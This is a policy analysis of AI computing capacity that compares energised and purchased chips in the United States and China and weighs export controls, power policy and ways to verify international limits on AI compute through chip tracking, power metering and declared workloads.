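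Running finished models depends on memory and communication between chips as well as computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes all three, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips contribute so much of the capacity to run agents that a delay in new chips could hold back the use of agents more than you would expect from a count in H100e.

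## Comparing the computing capacity of the United States and China

Most comparisons of American and Chinese computing capacity start from chip sales, so, like some forecasts, they count chips that are not yet running. A common argument is that the United States lacks the power to run its chips, while China has enough power but too few chips. Fortune (2026), for example, quotes an assessment that China is winning the technology race partly because of "an advantage in power generation". If the argument is right, comparisons based on purchases overstate the American lead.

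### Testing the argument about chips and power

China has a shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e, or 26 times as much computing power. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Some of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it used only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

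Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites even lower estimates from IFP of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. At 2.53 H100e each, that is 157,000 to 405,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

A national power shortage is very unlikely to be what limits Chinese AI, because China has ample electricity for so few chips. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger campus imply about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 2.3 gigawatts, a little more than twice the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. According to official figures, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though much of it was wind and solar, which are not always available. Individual sites may still have to wait for a connection.

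The United States already powers a great many AI chips, but has difficulty finding power for more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. If each of the 5.9 million chips in Nvidia's production this year needs at least as much power as a B300, together they need at least 12 gigawatts of IT power. A three-quarters share would need about 9 gigawatts, or 11 to 13 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. That is more than the 8.5 gigawatts Goldman Sachs counted for 2025, so to run that share, the United States has to build faster than it did last year or replace older chips.

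China also gets less computing from each unit of electricity. Nvidia's B200 performs about twice as many 16-bit operations per joule as Huawei's 910C, according to figures in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

Cheap electricity does little to make up for this. A B300, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses roughly 24,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $1,900 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware costs about $11,000 a year if it lasts five years, so halving the electricity price would save less than a tenth of that. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also finds that American data centres provide more computing for the money, but that the two countries would be extremely close if China had unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200.

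### Chips in China and chips rented abroad

The most detailed public estimate of Chinese compute is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four sources:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1.1 million |
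| Foreign chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows describe chips that should be in China, about 1.8 million H100e in all. These figures are nominal, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

China's legal imports are mostly H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but they count as only 224,000 H100e because their arithmetic is slow. Their memory is fast, so they are much more useful for running trained models than this figure suggests.

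Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to give a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips described in court cases and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The first gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000, but both ranges are wide, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that the authorities and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling.

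Rented chips are even harder to count, because Chinese companies can use them over the internet without importing anything and cloud providers do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips equal about 38,000 H100e, less than 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access.

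*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. It puts an upper bound of about 670,000 H100e on China's rentals, well below ChinaTalk's central estimate. Rented chips are probably closer to energised compute than chips in the other three categories, because customers normally pay for a working service. However, a contract can also reserve chips in an unfinished building.

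ChinaTalk checked its total by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need to train and run their models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The second author worked independently but described much of the method as guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes national totals in exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official figure of 788 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ of these per second, so the total equals about 800,000 H100e. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed instead would give only half as many.

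A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaFLOPS by the end of 2025. If this is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. But it is twice the June figure and far above the 1,037 exaFLOPS that the research firm IDC had projected for then. China may have added chips unusually fast, or officials may have changed what they count.

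Older targets show how such totals can overstate AI compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a planned national computing network with more than 300 exaFLOPS by 2025. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gives a goal of 105 exaFLOPS of AI compute for the same year. If both figures come from the same plan, AI accounts for only 35% of the 300 exaFLOPS, and the rest is for general-purpose machines and supercomputers.

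The 788 exaFLOPS reported in June 2025 is more than seven times the goal of 105 exaFLOPS, probably because the goal counted 32-bit operations, which take AI chips much longer than 16-bit ones. An H100 performs nearly 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones.

Some counts also include data centres that are planned but not built. Strider and SCSP count the centres that China had built by mid-2024 together with those it had announced. Tom's Hardware reported on plans for 39 Chinese data centres with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but there was no direct proof that China had the chips or would get them. Two former US officials estimated that China had closer to 25,000 such chips.

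### Idle Chinese data centres

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review relayed Chinese media reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. The figure covers only new facilities, so applying it to all Chinese compute would greatly exaggerate the idle share.

The evidence points to poor siting, unsuitable equipment and weak demand for what the data centres offered; a lack of power was not the main reason. Investors, many with little experience of AI, had put the centres in central and western China because electricity and land were cheap there, and had expected developers to rent the chips for training. Demand then shifted towards running models for users, which favours different hardware and sites closer to large cities.

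By 2026 the complaint was instead a shortage of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a tour of several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that this shortage was holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. The estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025 and ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, though Chinese companies would be well ahead of OpenAI if rented chips were also counted.

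A country can be short of computing capacity even while some of its chips sit idle. Blablová and Rahman point out that China's domestic chips are scattered among many developers, and a few thousand chips in a remote province are of little use to a company that needs one large cluster. The national computing network that CSIS describes is meant to pool capacity much as an electrical grid does. It could send small jobs to idle centres, but not large training runs.

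The idle centres of 2025 lowered China's utilisation more than its energised compute, except where operators had left racks empty or switched off.

### Why published ratios differ

Recent estimates of the American lead over China range from about fivefold to tenfold. Tao cites Epoch AI figures that give the United States about 70% of global AI compute and China 15%, and a RAND estimate that the lead in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the overall ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

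Much of this range could come from how rented chips are counted. If three-quarters of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had about 15 million. That is about eight times the 1.8 million in China, but only about five times the 2.8 million that Chinese companies could use. Some chips are on both sides of the second ratio, because Chinese companies rent them in American data centres.

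The ratio of US to Chinese computing capacity is much higher for new chips than for the total stock, because China bought many foreign chips before the rules tightened. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) estimated that if the United States banned exports, it would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. This ratio indicates how the balance is changing but doesn't measure how much compute each country can run today.

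In December 2026, IFP estimated that the five largest US developers would average about ten times the compute access of the five largest Chinese developers, a wider lead than the national ratio of about eight to one. This implies that the top five hold a larger share of the national total in the United States than in China. The word "access" suggests that the estimate counts chips developers can use, so it may already allow for a deployment lag.

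### How idle chips would change the ratio

The ratio of energised compute follows from the ratio of purchases and the idle share in each country:

energised ratio = nominal ratio × (1 − US idle share) ÷ (1 − Chinese idle share)

The table starts from a nominal ratio of eight to one, with "idle" meaning chips that cannot run yet.

| US chips idle | No Chinese chips idle | 20% of Chinese chips idle | 40% of Chinese chips idle |
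|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The two countries would have equal running compute only if 87.5% of American chips were idle while every Chinese chip ran. None of the evidence suggests an idle share close to that. All the racks Amazon expected to receive early between August and October 2026 total about 500,000 H100e, or 3% of the 15 million in the United States at the end of 2025. A deployment lag of one or two quarters, which includes every cause of delay, leaves roughly 20 to 40% of chips idle.

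More precise claims about the American lead are less reliable. The claim that it is at least five to one fails if more than 37.5% of American chips are idle, which can happen with a two-quarter lag. An idle share of 12.5% is enough to reduce the ratio from eight to one to seven to one, and a normal one-quarter lag would leave more chips idle than that. Arguing over whether the ratio is seven, eight or nine therefore makes little sense without specifying which chips are running.

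If chips in both countries wait equally long before running, the country whose stock is growing faster will have a smaller share of its chips running. Suppose every chip waits one quarter, and the American stock triples each year while the Chinese stock doubles. About 76% of American chips and 84% of Chinese chips would then be running, so a nominal American-to-Chinese ratio of 8 would fall to 7.2 for running chips.

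Uncertainty about China's capacity matters at least as much. If the United States has 15 million H100e, ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million for China gives a US-to-China ratio of between 3.1 and 8.3. Using the top of that interval instead of ChinaTalk's central estimate lowers the ratio about as much as assuming that 40% of American chips are idle.

### Export controls and power policy

Export controls mainly affect who can buy chips, while power policy affects how many of them can run. Suppose the United States has 15 million H100e, of which 3 million lack power, and China has 1.8 million, all running. The United States then has 6.7 times as much energised capacity as China. Powering the idle American chips would raise that ratio to 8.3. Export controls would have to reduce China's running compute by 20% to reach the same ratio, but they cannot switch off chips that China already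 has.

In the same example, exporting idle chips would shrink the American lead. If US companies sold 1 million unpowered H100e to China, and China ran them, American running compute would stay at 12 million H100e, but the ratio of American to Chinese running compute would fall from 6.7 to 4.3. China's power advantage would matter much more if it could buy many more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considers exports of 3 million H200s in one year. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this would add 3 million H100e, well over the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China now. At the H100's power needs, the chips would require about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power.

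Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad, so export controls mostly did not affect the largest category in ChinaTalk's estimate. In November 2026, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-owned companies.

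If the rule ended all remote access, China's total would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100e, and the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would rise from about 5 to 8 without any new chips or power plants. Enforcement is unlikely to be that complete. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 exports would double the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030, it could be between 5 and 17, depending on how quickly China expands its chip production. If the US government instead lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers, Rhodium Group expects the ratio to peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030.

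Rhodium Group compares the "installed base" in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. An installed base often means chips sold and not yet retired, so power shortages in the United States could make the country's lead in usable compute smaller than these ratios suggest.

The US government has also tried to speed up the power supply. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that in April President Trump issued two determinations covering grid equipment and large energy projects under the Defense Production Act, a law for strengthening industries important to national defence. More transformers would help data centres that are waiting for them, but not those that lack permits, cooling or electricians. The Carnegie Endowment also lists political opposition among the growing constraints on American construction, and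 federal support for equipment makers does little to overcome it.

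## Which measure rules and agreements on AI should use

Export controls apply to chip purchases. A government that wanted to monitor or limit AI development could instead base its rules on data centres or electricity, and two countries negotiating an agreement would face the same choice. A count of chips includes those that cannot run and does not show what the rest are used for. A count of facilities misses hidden sites and chips in storage. A limit on power lets computing capacity grow as chips become more efficient.

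### Tracking chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking the chips. They consider an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, either of which might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

They argue first that inspectors may not find every data centre. A training run on 100,000 H100s would be easy to spot at a single site, but a government could split it among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government could afford it. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and the world already has hundreds of larger data centres, so a site that size could go unnoticed.

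More efficient chips make such sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold annual improvement in performance per watt. At that rate, the same computing would need 1.5 megawatts after three years. At the 1.4-fold rate implied by Epoch AI's record sites, it would need 2.2 megawatts.

Most data centres also have little to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, other work accounted for more than 80% of data centres' power consumption. If a rule covered every medium-sized site, inspectors would therefore have to enter many irrelevant buildings, including some that house classified government networks. This argument is getting weaker, since BloombergNEF expects AI to make up more than half of US data-centre capacity by 2030.

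Chip production is concentrated in fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could record new chips there and follow them to their data centres. Owners would register every sale and move, and inspectors would check random samples, perhaps with cameras to confirm that the chips stayed in place. Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the response time limits how far away a chip can be. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

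The chips that companies already own are the weak point, because nobody has tracked them centrally. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips to take more than a year to become the bulk of the stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips made after tracking begins will make up 60% of it after one year. If an agreement slows growth to 1.3-fold, they will make up 23%. A strict limit on production would therefore keep the untracked chips important for longer.

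Searching for buildings may still work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but relying more on the chips.

### What a chip count leaves out

An inspector who knows where every chip is still doesn't know what the chips are running. The same 10,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers declare what they use their chips for. Inspectors would check that the declarations are true and leave out no large amount of computing, and that the declared work follows the rules. The paper proposes these checks in addition to tracking chips from manufacture to destruction.

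To test a declaration, inspectors could re-run random parts of the work on computers that both sides trust. They could then calculate how much of the chips' running time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × expected utilisation)

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3, the run would take about 4.2 million chip-hours. The developer could have used the other 3 million, or 42%, for a secret project, or it could have run the declared job at only 23% utilisation.

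Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers to reach the expected utilisation, though this would mean giving technical assistance to a rival. Setting a lower expected utilisation would cause fewer false alarms but let cheats hide more computation.

An agreement that only limits how much computing power each side may own doesn't need this kind of monitoring. Inspectors need a declaration of ownership and a way to find undeclared chips. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors can ignore what the chips are used for. Such a limit would expose fewer company secrets than a limit on training runs, but it would also restrict harmless uses of AI.

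### Estimating operations from electricity use

Inspectors could also estimate the amount of computing from the chips' power draw. Baker and colleagues multiply the power at each moment by the chips' energy efficiency and add up the results. If the efficiency is constant, this reduces to:

operations = energy used × operations per joule

Inspectors who metered a hall's energy use would have to know which chips were inside to estimate how many operations it had performed. Suppose a hall of H100s draws 10 megawatts of IT power for 90 days, which is 7.8 × 10¹³ joules (a joule is the energy of one watt for one second). At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, with each chip drawing its full 1.45 kilowatts, the hall performs about 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ in total. That is roughly what Dean assumes OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. If the hall contained GB200s instead, the same meter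 reading would correspond to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Even then, operations per joule depend on the job. A chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and it also uses power to move data and to stay on. The number format affects the energy each operation needs. Raising the clock speed increases power more than it increases the number of operations. In training, chips often repeat calculations instead of fetching stored results, so they perform more operations than the model requires.

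One power record may therefore fit several jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could list those jobs and ask the developer to show the results of one of them. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job, but a cheating developer might be able to imitate the expected pattern.

A meter for a whole building would also measure the electricity used by cooling and ordinary processors, which inspectors would have to estimate and subtract. Meters on individual chips would be more precise, but the world would need millions of them. In either case, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

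Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit rules under which a small share of undeclared computing is tolerable. That share will matter more as algorithms improve. They also prefer to account for the use of AI chips rather than electricity, because electricity has many other uses.

### What existing rules count

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second of theoretical peak capacity for clusters housed in one data centre and joined by fast networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later White House executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, instead defines a data-centre project by its electricity demand. The European Union's reporting rules use the rated power of installed equipment.

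The table converts the three thresholds into chips, using 8-bit operations for the first and a peak PUE of 1.4 for the second.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed to reach it | GB200s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁰ peak operations per second | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| US permitting order | More than 100 MW of new load for AI | 49,000 | 34,000 |
| EU reporting rules | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | 340 | 240 |

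A site needs almost the same number of H100s to reach either of the two American thresholds, one for power and one for operations. With GB200s, it needs 70% more chips to reach the power threshold than the operations threshold. A threshold fixed in megawatts, unlike one fixed in operations, therefore allows more computing with each generation of chips.

The 2023 threshold was ambiguous because the order did not specify a number format. If the threshold is measured in 16-bit operations, reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s. It was closest to a measure of installed compute. Racks in a warehouse would not count because they are not networked, and a finished cluster has the same theoretical peak whether or not it has enough power. A company with 40,000 H100s at each of two sites would have stayed below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart thought that effective tracking would need a lower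 threshold, backed by inspections.

The EU threshold is low enough to cover even the 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart, if their operators report them. Each year, operators give the European Commission both the rated power of their installed IT equipment and the energy it consumed, so officials can calculate an average load:

average load = IT energy consumed ÷ (installed IT power × hours in the year)

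A site with 100 megawatts of installed equipment that used 438 gigawatt-hours in a year had an average load of 50%. Half of its racks may have had no power, or all of them may have run at half load, and the annual figures don't show which.

The reported figures lag behind construction. If a site had 20 megawatts of equipment until the end of June and 100 megawatts afterwards, its operator would report the year's average, about 60 megawatts, by the following May. The rules also require a measure of server capacity, but operators can estimate it from the part numbers of ordinary processors, so it is probably a poor guide to AI chips. The European Commission and national governments must keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

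The EU designed both these rules and its planned changes to them to track sustainability. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July draft that would require operators to measure IT energy at each rack and would give each data centre a public label for its energy and water efficiency. Rack-level meters could help show which racks have power, if officials received the individual readings. However, the draft exempts data centres that support defence, and it leaves whether to audit reported data to a review due by the end of 2028. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinise the proposed rules.

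### Stored chips as a reserve

None of these thresholds covers chips in a warehouse. This hardly matters for a sustainability label, but it matters in an agreement between rivals, because the owner could bring the stored chips into use.

A limit on energised compute would encourage countries to build reserves of chips without power, because those chips would not count towards it. A limit on purchases would encourage countries to buy chips before it took effect, and it would take time to slow the growth of running compute because they could still install chips they already had. If all chip sales had stopped at the end of 2025, the world's running compute could still have grown by about 25% with a three-month deployment lag, or by two-thirds with a six-month lag.

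Suppose Country A and Country B each run 1 million H100e. Country A also has 237,000 B300s (600,000 H100e) in storage, while Country B has no other chips. The table shows how much each country could run under each of three possible limits.

| Limit | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 million H100e energised | 1 million | 1 million |
| No further purchases | 1.6 million | 1 million |
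| At most 1.2 million H100e owned | 1.2 million | 1.2 million, after buying 200,000 |

Country A could quickly break the limit on energised compute, even though the limit looks fair. With about 500 megawatts of spare IT power in finished buildings, it could probably run all 1.6 million H100e within three months, the time CoreWeave once needed to install new hardware. To do the same, Country B would first have to find a seller. Under the ban on purchases, Country A could reach the same 60% lead legally. The limit on ownership would remove the reserve, but Country A would have to give up 400,000 H100e it had already paid for, so it might refuse to sign.

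Country A could also gain from its reserve without using more power. If its running chips are H100s, it could switch off 344,000 of them and use their 500 megawatts for the stored B300s. Its running compute would rise to about 1.26 million H100e, with no change in its metered electricity use. Halls designed for air-cooled H100s would have to be refitted with liquid cooling, but an agreement that limited only megawatts would allow the swap.

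Country A's reserve would lose around $210 million in value a month as the chips aged, at the rate of about $900 per chip per month estimated earlier for Amazon's racks. A company would try to avoid this loss, but a government might accept it for the sake of security. Amazon's case also shows that a company can hold a large stock of idle chips for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors could not treat every such stock as preparation for cheating.

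They could instead require owners to declare stored racks and keep them under seals and cameras. This would not stop Country A from using its chips, but Country B would know when the racks left storage. The length of the warning would depend on how soon Country A could house and power the racks. If it had no finished buildings for them, it would need at least several months. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took eight months, even in an existing warehouse. If Country A had to wait for new power lines, it could need years. An agreement to limit energised compute would therefore have to cover empty data halls with spare power as well as chips in storage.
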